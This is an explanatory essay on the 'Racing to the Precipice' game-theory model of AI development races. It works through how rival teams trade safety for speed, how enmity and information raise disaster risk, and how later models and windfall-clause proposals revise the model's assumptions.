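# AI race models that subtract safety from capability: the racing-to-the-precipice model and its results

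## The racing-to-the-precipice model

Racing to the precipice is a game-theory model of a competition to build the first advanced artificial intelligence. Each of several teams can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but the winning team's AI may be a disaster for everyone, including the losing teams. The model is used to work out how much safety the teams will give up in order to be first.

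Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (October 2013), an eight-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. Carl Shulman worked on the paper while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's notice of the paper, the journal *AI & Society* published it in July 2015. This was the online version, and the print version followed in 2016 (volume 31, pages 201 to 206).

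The model assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to make finishing first worth a great deal. Armstrong and his co-authors cite earlier arguments that such machines would be dangerous without careful control, but the model assumes only that there is some probability of an AI disaster, which rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions. It does not specify what the disaster would be or how an AI would cause it.

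### The rules of the race

There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is how far it would get in the race if it took no safety precautions. Each team's capability is drawn independently and at random from between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely. A team cannot raise its capability by spending more or hiring better people. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies this set-up to a race between two states and suggests thinking of capability as the result of things in place before the race, such as a country's economic output and its military spending.

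Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s. The team with the highest score wins, meaning it builds the first AI.

The safety level s is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.8 therefore takes 0.8 off a team's score and leaves a 20% chance of disaster if that team wins. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly describes the same kind of race, with safety as a penalty on a team's performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that this makes no sense if read literally. If precautions only lowered performance, no team would take any, even without rivals. In the 2013 model, precautions also benefit the winner because they reduce the chance of disaster,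 which is certain at s = 0.

Only the winner's safety level affects whether the AI is safe, so a careful team that comes second makes no difference. A reckless team can't cause a disaster from behind either, because a team whose AI is the first to go wrong has by definition won the race.

The interval's upper end, μ, measures how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting. The most any team can gain by dropping its precautions is one point, by going from s = 1 to s = 0. If μ is 10, teams will often be several points apart in capability, and a team two points behind cannot catch up however many precautions it drops. If μ is 0.5, no two teams are more than half a point apart, and any team can overtake a fully cautious rival by cutting enough corners. Because the model subtracts safety from capability, a unit of safety lowers every team's score by the same amount.

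The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and his co-authors call this a strong assumption, and in their own version the team with the lower score sometimes wins.

### What the teams want

A winner whose AI works gets a payoff of 1. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, whoever caused it. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, a payoff between 0 and 1, where e stands for enmity.

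Enmity runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave this case out of the model. They also assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other team.

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, titled *AI arms race*, one reader asked whether the model contained anything specific to AI and offered two substitutes. In a race to master bioengineering, the winner becomes healthy and wealthy, the losers may get part of that health and wealth, and the disaster is a plague that wipes out everyone. In a race for a superweapon, the winner rules the world and the losers live as second-class citizens in a peaceful empire, unless somebody uses the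 weapon and everyone dies. The two races have the same rules but differ in how much of the prize reaches the losers, and so in enmity, e, which would be fairly low for bioengineering and high for the superweapon. Armstrong and colleagues themselves say that the model can apply to other technology races in which the first to arrive has a large advantage.

Since no team can be sure how things will turn out, each tries to maximise its expected utility. This is the average of the possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. With two teams it comes to

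expected utility = (chance of winning) × (own s) + (chance of losing) × (1 − e) × (rival's s).

Suppose two teams have equal chances of winning, both have a safety level of 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. Each team wins half the time, and its prize is then worth 0.6 on average. The other half of the time, the rival's AI is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the losing team. Each team's expected utility is the average of the two, 0.45. A team is tempted to cut corners because lowering its safety level, s, improves its chance of winning, but doing so also makes winning worth less.

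### One race in numbers

The following example of a race is not from the 2013 paper. It takes two teams' safety levels as given, without yet considering whether the teams chose well.

| | Capability (c) | Safety level (s) | Score (c − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger team | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weaker team | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The weaker team wins, 0.4 to 0.3. Its safety level is 0.3, so its AI has a 30% chance of working and a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the stronger team had won with the precautions it chose, the risk would have been 40%.

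Neither team is likely to keep its safety level, though, if both can revise their choices. Suppose enmity is 0.5. The stronger team is losing, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it cuts its safety level from 0.6 to 0.49, its score rises to 0.41, it wins, and its expected utility rises to 0.49. (The disaster risk falls from 70% to 51%, because the new winner is more careful than the old one.) The weaker team is now losing and gets 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. If it cuts its safety level from 0.3 to 0.28, its score rises to 0.42 and it wins again, with an expected utility of 0.28. The stronger team then does better by cutting to 0.47, after which the weaker team does better by cutting to 0.26 than by losing.

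Each cut in safety is small and benefits the team that makes it. The cuts stop when the weaker team would rather lose to a rival whose AI has a reasonable chance of working than win with an AI that will probably fail. How soon that happens depends on enmity. With e = 0, the weaker team would never have responded to the stronger team's first cut, because a rival's AI with a 49% chance of working would have been worth 0.49 to it, compared with 0.28 for its own.

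The point where such a process stops is a Nash equilibrium, the paper's central concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* roughly defines it as a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. The safety levels in the table are not an equilibrium, since the stronger team can do better by moving to 0.49. Armstrong and colleagues skip the steps that lead to the equilibrium, but they defend its use by describing them. In practice, teams might reduce their safety a little, then a little more, each in response to the others, which Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet effect, or a race to the bottom.

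An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the best-known example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with less than they could have had. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* describes each team as taking "the correct amount of safety precautions", but "correct" here means only that the amount is best for that team given what its rivals are doing. It may be far below what the teams would choose if they could bind themselves to a common standard.

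Each team in the model also chooses one safety level and cannot change it during the race. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a real laboratory might raise its precautions sharply if its leaders came to believe that their current work was dangerous, and gave this as a reason to doubt the paper's conclusions about teams' knowledge of their own progress. The commenter is right that the model omits this possibility. Armstrong and colleagues had listed a dynamic process among the refinements they were setting aside, along with uncertain information about capabilities and different levels of enmity between different teams, and judged the simple version "enough to gain useful insights".

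### What the teams know

The equilibrium depends on what teams know when they choose, and the paper derives the equilibrium under three conditions. The teams always know the rules, the number of competitors, the level of enmity and the interval from 0 to μ, but what they know about the capabilities themselves differs between conditions.

With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They are therefore all in the same position, and in the equilibrium the paper studies, they all choose the same safety level. The team with the highest capability wins, but beforehand each of the n teams can only estimate its chance of winning as 1/n.

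With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team can now base its safety level on its capability, so its strategy becomes a rule that gives a safety level for every capability it might have. If μ is 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 knows that any given rival has a 90% chance of being weaker.

Under public information, every team knows every team's capability. If one team has a capability of 0.9 and its rival 0.7, both can work out how much safety the weaker team would have to give up to take the lead.

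The no-information condition assumes that organisations do not know how capable they are, though they generally have some idea. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that it was nonetheless close to the situation in AI research. People knew what resources and knowledge they had, but could not tell how much they could achieve with these because they did not know how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and his co-authors are more doubtful. They treat the condition as a lower limit on what states could know, because a real state would probably have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. Their reading seems safer, and complete ignorance is still a useful point of comparison even if no actual race has matched it.

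### The headline claims

Armstrong and colleagues use the equilibria to identify what makes a disaster more or less likely. They report that, under all three information conditions, the risk falls as μ rises, that is, as capability comes to matter more than corner-cutting. The risk rises with enmity. It usually rises with the number of teams too, but under private information extra teams make the race safer if μ is high enough. They were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any capability, even its own. They class this as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowing something. In the abstract, they state without qualification that the danger increases the more the teams know, but in the body of the paper they allow that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

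The paper also draws practical advice from these claims. The technology largely fixes μ, so people can only steer research towards approaches in which recklessness gains little. Enmity is easier to influence, and the paper suggests building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival efforts into joint projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. With less enmity, the teams might also agree to keep their precautions above the equilibrium level. Armstrong and colleagues are more hesitant about information. They would encourage teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when either is higher, but they concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement between the teams would need.

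## What subtracting safety from capability assumes

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the score, c − s, in a single sentence. They give no argument for subtracting safety from capability instead of combining the two in some other way. Anyone who uses this score accepts five claims about safety:

1. Precautions always lower a team's score and never raise it.
2. Every extra point of safety costs the same, from the first to the last.
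3. A strong team and a weak team pay the same price.
4. A team can reach perfect safety by giving up one unit of score.
5. The amount of score a team gives up is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

### The price of a precaution

Precautions don't always slow a developer down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and good at driving. A company that skimps on safety may therefore fall behind. In their own model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and an adjustable number sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A high number means a large "safety tax", a term they take from Paul Christiano for the extra cost of deploying an AI that shares human values over an equivalent one that doesn't.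 The number can also be zero or negative, in which case developers face little or no trade-off, whereas a score of c − s always imposes one.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* similarly objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. A defender of the model could reply that teams would take those precautions anyway, and that s counts only the precautions that slow a team down. But then a team with s = 0 would still have taken some precautions, so it would be strange for its AI to be certain to cause a disaster, as it is in the model.

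The model also assumes that a given increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount at every safety level. Going from s = 0 to s = 0.1 takes 0.1 off the score, and so does going from 0.9 to 1. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, by contrast, safety grows with the square root of the computing power that a developer devotes to it, so doubling safety takes four times as much computing power.

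In the 2013 model, skill also does not reduce the score a team loses by taking precautions. A team with a capability of 9 and a team with a capability of 1 each lose one unit by taking full precautions. If the stronger team ends up safer, this is because it can lose a unit with less risk of losing the race, and its engineers need not be any better at safety work. Every team also knows exactly how much score it will lose. Jensen and colleagues instead let developers differ in how productive they are at safety work. They also let developers disagree about how hard safety is, so one who believes it is easy sees less need to invest in it.

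### Perfect safety and its double role

The model subtracts safety from capability one for one, so a team that gives up one full unit of capability is perfectly safe, and its AI cannot cause a disaster. The model can therefore give a disaster risk of exactly zero, which few people would believe of a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the subtraction, but they concede in a note that even very strict precautions might not eliminate the risk from biological research. They cite Lipsitch and Inglesby, who found about one accidental infection per 100 full-time person-years of work in high-security laboratories.

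*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula in which safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk in each period. If a year of work halves the risk, a quarter of the original risk remains after two years and an eighth after three, and no finite amount of work brings it to zero. With a formula like this, a race could still become very safe, but any result of zero risk would become one of low risk.

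The most restrictive of the five claims is probably that a single number, s, is both the amount of capability given up for safety and the chance of avoiding a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can lead to. It models two states that can either race to build a superintelligent AI or pause, and it treats safety as "a tax on capability", as Armstrong and colleagues do. A pausing state has a safety level of 1 and a racing state one of 0.85, because the paper uses surveys of AI researchers to put the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

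The subtraction turns this estimate of danger into an estimate of speed. A racing state gains 0.15 on a pausing rival, and if the two are equally capable, the paper's formula gives the racing state an 82% chance of winning (with σ, the uncertainty about the technology, at 0.1). If the surveys had suggested a 30% chance of catastrophe, the same formula would have given it a 95% chance. But researchers' belief that AI is more dangerous is not evidence that racing is faster.

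A model can keep safety and capability separate. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, describes a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster by some factor, while taking precautions separately reduces a developer's payoff. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement of their own model, which would at least allow a team to give up capability for precautions that turn out not to work.

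### The price compared with the range

Setting the penalty for perfect safety at one unit, rather than two or ten, doesn't limit the model, because changing the penalty is equivalent to changing the range of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from rescaling the scores. Suppose that perfect safety lowers a team's score by k units, so that the score is c − ks, and that capabilities still lie between 0 and μ. Dividing every team's score by k gives c/k − s and doesn't change which team wins. The rescaled capabilities, c/k, lie between 0 and μ/k, with every value equally likely. Since the teams care only about who wins and how safe the winner is, they face the same choices as in a race with a score of c − s and capabilities between 0 and μ/k.

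The race therefore stays the same if we double both the range of the teams' possible capabilities and the amount that full safety subtracts from capability. For example, a race with a range of 1 and a subtraction of 2 is the same as a race with a range of 0.5 and a subtraction of 1. The model's μ is the ratio of the range to the subtraction.

Full safety lowers a team's score by twice the largest possible capability lead when μ is 0.5, but by a tenth of that lead when μ is 10. At μ = 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 points on average, and 81% of the time the stronger team could take every precaution and still beat a rival that took none.

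Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ slightly differently, as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On their reading, a higher μ means that firms probably give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety. This interpretation works only because capabilities start at 0. If every team's capability rose by 100, each would give up only a tiny share of its score for full safety, but the race would be no safer, because the gaps between the teams would not change. It is better to think of μ as the weight of skill against corner-cutting.

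### Why the risk falls as μ rises

A team gains from a small cut in safety only if it would otherwise have lost narrowly, and such close races are rarer when the range of capabilities is wider.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability and have both chosen a safety level of s. One of them considers a cut of 0.01. This would win it the races in which it would have been behind by less than 0.01, and the probability of such a race is about 0.01/μ, which is 2% if μ is 0.5 and only 0.1% if μ is 10. Each of these races is worth an extra s × e to the team, the difference between winning and losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won half of all races anyway, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail in each of them, so the cut costs it 0.005 on average. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

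(0.01/μ) × s × e = 0.005, so s = μ/(2e).

If the answer is above 1, both teams choose full safety. Doubling μ halves what a team gains by cutting safety but doesn't change what it loses, so the teams settle on twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

The calculations are different when teams know something about capabilities, but the risk falls there too. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams with an enmity of 0.5:

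| Range (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

Bova and colleagues use μ = 2 as their standard example because they consider such a race "neither especially safe nor especially dangerous". In the public information case, which they study, μ = 2 gives a 23% chance of disaster. They also write that with μ = 10 the winner is more than 95% likely to guarantee full safety, but 95% is the chance of avoiding disaster. The winner chooses full safety only when it leads by at least 0.5, the level of enmity, which happens in 90% of races. In the other 10% it takes some risk, and about half of those races end in disaster.

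If μ is 0, all teams are equally capable and the least careful one always wins. Suppose two teams both have a safety level of 0.8, so each wins half the time. With an enmity of 0.5, each has an expected utility of 0.6. Either could drop to 0.79, win every time, and get 0.79. Its rival would then drop to 0.78, and so on, and neither has a reason to stop before zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that when μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. This result requires some enmity, since a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to undercut anyone.

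### Choosing technologies where recklessness gains little

Armstrong and colleagues advise steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gains little, that is, approaches with a low k.

The model partly supports this. Suppose μ is 1 and a new approach halves the capability that every team loses by being fully safe. The race becomes equivalent to one in which μ is 2, so the disaster risk in the table falls from 56% to 19% under private information and from 42% to 23% under public information. Reducing the capability lost to safety never makes the race more dangerous.

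But the same arithmetic also supports making the teams less equal, which Armstrong and colleagues do not propose. Doubling the inequality between teams, while leaving the capability lost to safety unchanged, would reduce the risk by just as much. Anyone who accepts this model as a reason to reduce the capability lost to safety should also accept it as a reason to increase inequality, although the weaker teams would be harder to persuade. Jensen and colleagues reach a related conclusion without using the subtraction. In their model, a small subsidy to a single developer can make things worse, but a large enough one makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can be careful without falling behind.

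The model also assumes that a given amount of safety reduces every team's capability equally. It compares a race in which everyone uses a safer approach with one in which everyone uses a riskier approach, and leaves out the possibility that one team abandons the safer approach because the riskier one is faster. A funder can therefore use the model to judge which technology would be better for everybody to use, but it gives no reason to think that competing teams would stick to that technology.

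Other researchers have questioned whether reducing the performance sacrificed for safety is enough. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asks users of its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* to imagine a breakthrough that makes many, but not all, AI systems safe with relatively little loss of performance, and to consider whether AI would then always be safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough and that people also need to think about how to deploy and govern it.

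*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports this with a different kind of model, in which two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances in the background. Faster safety research makes the firms more likely to hold back. But even if it advances almost as fast as the firms possibly could, there is still an equilibrium in which both race. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the risk falls to zero once safety takes little enough away from capability and the teams know nothing about their capabilities. I would not rely on that result, because it also assumes that a team can reach perfect safety by giving up a finite amount of capability.

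### Assumptions that accompany the subtraction

Armstrong and colleagues combine the subtraction with four assumptions unrelated to how much safety lowers a team's score. Capabilities are uniformly distributed, the team with the top score always wins, the teams all choose once and at the same time, and only the winner can cause a disaster. One could change any of these and still define the score as c − s.

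Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the uniform draw for simplicity and think that little depends on it. This seems right for the effect of μ, at least when teams have no information. The shape of the draw then matters only through the probability of a near-tie, and stretching any shape over a wider range makes near-ties rarer. Assuming that teams draw their capability at all is a bigger step, because real developers buy much of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. They admit that if states could choose how much to spend, some might stay out of the race, just as most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

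A model can also subtract safety from capability and give the lower score some chance of winning. Emery-Xu et al. and Roussel et al. both do this, using a formula based on the difference between two scores of the form c − s.

Teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot wait to see what happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets each firm change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Roussel and colleagues keep the single choice but list it among the limitations of their model. They expect that in a longer race a state would pause for as long as it valued extra safety more than getting ahead of its rival.

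Roussel and colleagues point out that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligent AI, which could also cause a disaster. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, every developer can cause a disaster independently, so if two developers each have an 80% chance of avoiding one, the chance that both do is 64%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses a hazard that all developers share.

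Emery-Xu and colleagues test this assumption while keeping the subtraction. They make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels, and find that the teams take fewer precautions the more the loser's level counts. A unit of safety still lowers a team's score by the same amount, but the team now gets only part of the benefit. If neither team knows any capabilities, μ and enmity are both 1, and the top score always wins, their formula gives each team a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner's level counts, and 0.25 when both levels count equally. The disaster risk rises from 50% to 75%.

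## Why enmity raises the risk

Under the two-team formula s = μ/(2e), teams with twice the enmity (e) choose half the safety (s). Armstrong and colleagues derive the formula for any number of teams. Their derivation can also be used to separate the part of this result that comes from the teams' feelings about losing from the part that comes from subtracting safety from capability.

### The equilibrium when nobody knows any capability

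Suppose n teams have all chosen the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε while its rivals stay at s.

With more than two teams, the cut still raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Say the most capable rival has a capability of 0.4. The cut then changes the result only if the team's own capability is between 0.4 − ε and 0.4. The chance of this is ε/μ, and it would be the same if that rival's capability were 0.2 or 0.3.

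Winning one of these close races instead of losing it is still worth e × s, so the cut gains the team ε × es/μ.

The number of teams does affect the cost. The team would have won only 1/n of the races anyway, so making its AI less safe by ε costs it ε/n. (The effect of the lower safety on the few extra races it wins is too small to matter.) The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal:

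es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

Safety again can't exceed 1, so the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en.

At any safety level above this one, a team gains more than it loses by cutting safety. Teams stop cutting at this level because each cut makes everyone's AI more likely to fail, which lowers the value of winning.

For two teams and μ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Enmity (e) | Safety level (s) | Disaster risk |
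|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

The derivation covers only tiny cuts in safety, but larger changes wouldn't raise a team's expected utility either. With an enmity of 1, each team has an expected utility of 0.125. A team that dropped its safety from 0.25 to 0.15 would win 68% of the time, but its expected utility would fall to 0.102. If it raised its safety to 0.35, it would win only 32% of the time, and its expected utility would be 0.112.

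The risk rises fastest when enmity is still fairly low. Raising enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 50 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern when teams know each other's capabilities. If small leads are decisive, a race can become extremely dangerous while enmity is still low. The pattern is discouraging for anyone trying to build trust between bitter rivals, because reducing enmity from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk in the table only from 75% to 72%. The same reduction in a milder rivalry, from 0.35 to 0.25, would eliminate a 29% risk.

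### How much of this needs the subtraction

The same reasoning works for other kinds of race in which only the winner's safety matters. Let g be the amount by which a team's chance of winning rises for each unit of safety it gives up. A team stops cutting its safety when

e × s × g = its chance of winning.

In the 2013 model, g is 1/μ and the chance of winning is 1/n, which gives the formula above. The subtraction affects only g, while enmity comes from the payoffs. If enmity rises, the left side becomes larger than the right, so a team that was content with its safety level now gains by lowering it.

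The effect therefore has the same direction in models that don't subtract safety from capability, provided that cutting safety helps a team to win. A maker of self-driving cars whose customers insist on safety would have no reason to skimp on it, however much it hated its competitors. The product s × g must also fall as teams cut their safety, because otherwise the cuts would never reach a new balance. This always holds when safety is subtracted from capability, since g is then constant.

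The size of the effect does depend on the subtraction. Safety falls by exactly half when enmity doubles because g is constant. Suppose instead that a team gains the most speed from the first precautions it drops and progressively less from the others. If g were proportional to s, for example, doubling enmity would reduce safety by 29%.

Luck also changes g. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the lower score sometimes wins, two states that know no capabilities choose

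s = μ / (2e × [F(μ) − F(0)]).

The expression in square brackets is 1 if the higher score always wins, and it shrinks towards zero as luck becomes more important. If luck reduces it to 0.5, each state gains half as much from cutting its safety, and the states choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum. Halving enmity would have the same effect. Raising enmity never makes the states safer, whether each knows neither state's capability, only its own, or both.

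*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* provides some support for the link between enmity and risk, using a model that doesn't subtract safety from capability. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a lab that reaches higher capability sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, racing leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% if the labs follow a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap. In a milder scenario, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, it closes 69% of the gap.

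These percentages depend on removing the contest before making each lab count the danger it creates for the others. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains only 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the milder one. The paper also sets how strongly speed affects the prize so that the labs race at a speed assumed in advance. The labs' other motives can't fully explain that speed, so the contest has to account for the rest. The model is good evidence that the stakes of losing matter in other kinds of race, but not of how much they matter.

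### What enmity contains

Enmity, e, is the ratio of how bad a firm considers a rival's success to how bad it considers a disaster. Bova and colleagues explain that with e = 0.4, a firm considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity can therefore change because people change their minds about the disaster, even if their hostility toward rivals stays the same.

The easiest way to see this is to start with payoffs that keep the two apart, as Roussel and colleagues do in their model of a pause. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W is the advantage of winning over losing, and C is the cost of a disaster. To compare this with the 2013 model, we need a disaster to be worth 0 and a safe win to be worth 1. Adding C to all three payoffs gives 1 + C, 1 − W + C and 0. Dividing them by 1 + C then gives 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0. This no more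 affects the teams' choices than converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit affects which day is the hottest. The middle payoff in the 2013 model is 1 − e, so

e = W/(1 + C).

A team that thinks a disaster would be worse therefore behaves exactly like a team with less enmity. Suppose W is 1, so a team that loses to a safe rival gets nothing. If C is 0, a disaster is no worse than losing, and enmity is 1. If C is 1, a disaster is as far below losing as winning is above it, and enmity falls to 0.5. In the two-team race with μ = 0.5, this lowers the risk from 75% to 50%. If C is 3, the risk is zero, even though the teams want to beat each other just as much as before.

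The 2013 model already covers cases where C exceeds 1, although Roussel and colleagues present these as a departure from it. W is between 0 and 1 in their model, so W/(1 + C) is also between 0 and 1, however large C becomes. Any enmity below 1 means that a disaster is worse than a rival's success. Where their conclusions differ from the 2013 paper's, the cause must be another change they made, such as giving states only two safety levels to choose from.

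W can be large for different reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states may already be rivals, or that the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would threaten a state's security. They suggest that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to sacrifice much safety to build a new fighter jet first, because coming second does them little harm. Building trust may help when the cause is an old rivalry, but it helps less when the technology would leave the loser defenceless.

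They also find that teams take at least as many precautions when disasters are worse for them on average. They suggest that democracies may mind disasters more than autocracies do, because research on wars has found that democracies take more care to avoid casualties. If so, a democracy would take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because its rival would be less careful. Whether attitudes to battle deaths carry over to technological accidents is an open question.

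### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about the cost of a disaster. It models players who decide when to deploy an advanced AI, and finds that a worse disaster doesn't discourage them, because the loser suffers as much as the winner and the cost "cancels out". A worse disaster even widens the "suicide region", the set of conditions under which players deploy although the expected result is negative.

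The same cancellation occurs in the 2013 model, but only in half of the team's calculation. With the separate payoffs, winning is worth s − (1 − s)C, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C. The difference is s × W, which does not depend on C, so the cost of a disaster would not matter to a team that could decide only whether to win.

However, the team also decides how careful to be. Each time that cutting safety turns a safe win into a disaster, the team loses 1 + C, the whole distance between the two. The gain and the cost of a cut are now equal when

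sW/μ = (1 + C)/n, so s = μ(1 + C)/(Wn),

which is the earlier formula with e replaced by W/(1 + C).

The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer's own choices make its AI safer. Fear of a disaster gives nobody a reason to hold back if the danger is the same whoever deploys and whatever they do, but it should affect how long a laboratory tests if longer testing reduces the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms are more likely to slow down and let safety research catch up when a disaster is more likely. The paper keeps the harm from a disaster fixed, but it too lets a firm lower the danger through its own behaviour. That assumption seems closer to the position of a developer that has not yet deployed its system.

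The cancellation does matter for how to punish recklessness. A penalty that falls only on the team responsible for a disaster can't cancel out, since the other teams don't pay it. Take two teams with μ = 0.5, W = 1 and C = 0, which choose a safety level of 0.25. If a disaster becomes worse by 0.5 for everyone, they raise it to 0.375. Now suppose that only the team responsible is worse off by 0.5. Winning is then worth s − 0.5(1 − s), losing is still worth nothing, and each unit of safety cut costs 1.5 in the half of races that the team wins. The balance is

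[s − 0.5(1 − s)]/0.5 = 1.5/2,

which gives a safety level of 0.58. The penalty works better than the shared cost because it also makes winning less attractive.

*Strategic Preemption* likewise finds that large enough private liability removes the suicide region. Nobody can collect a fine after a disaster that kills everyone, but the paper argues that a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be that bad, so it still has to worry about smaller disasters that courts would survive. That argument is reasonable, though it leaves liability weakest for exactly the disasters that the 2013 model is mainly about.

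### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, saying only that this is "beyond the scope of the current paper". In terms of the separate payoffs, such a team's W would be greater than 1 + C.

The derivation of the formula for s doesn't require enmity to be 1 or less, so the formula would still work for higher values. For example, with two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 2, each team would choose a safety level of 0.125, and the risk of disaster would be 87.5%.

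A losing team hopes that the winner has been careful if enmity is below 1, but careless if it is above 1. Above 1, the losing team would also sabotage the winner's safety work if it could, and would have a reason to keep its own safety research secret in case a rival used it.

High enmity could also make safety agreements impossible. If two teams agree on a common safety level s, each has an expected utility of s(1 − e/2), where e is their enmity. If enmity is below 2, both benefit from agreeing on a higher safety level. Above 2, both benefit from a lower one, and they would most prefer an agreement that makes disaster certain. Armstrong and colleagues leave out such cases, so they can recommend agreements without first asking whether the teams want to avoid disaster.

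### Sharing the winnings

If enmity depends on how much better it is to win than to lose, sharing the prize is one way to reduce it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of world economic output. Its main concerns are inequality and unemployment. It argues that American company law allows such a promise, partly because a windfall is so unlikely that signing costs a company little in expectation.

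Bova and colleagues add this promise to the 2013 model and find that it could also reduce the risk of a disaster. The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of its winnings. The parameter e_wc measures how much a firm minds giving to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. At 0, a donation is as good to the firm as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the winner pledges half of its winnings, and e_wc is 0.4. A safe winner keeps half, worth 0.5, and values the donated half at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. The loser values the half that the winner keeps at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it values the donation as much as the winner does, at 0.3, for a total of 0.55. The gap between winning and losing has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25. As a share of the winner's 0.8, it is 0.3125, which is the new effective enmity. In general, the pledge multiplies enmity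 by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ × e_wc),

which in this case is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

The factor is below 1 whenever e_wc is below 1. A pledge therefore makes the race safer even if the firms would rather see a rival win than have the money go to those causes, as long as they prefer both outcomes to a disaster. The donated money goes to the same place whoever wins, so the firms gain nothing by racing for it.

For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, this half pledge raises the safety level from 0.5 to 0.8 and cuts the disaster risk from 50% to 20%. Each team's expected utility also rises, from 0.375 to 0.54, because the prize, though smaller, is much more likely to exist.

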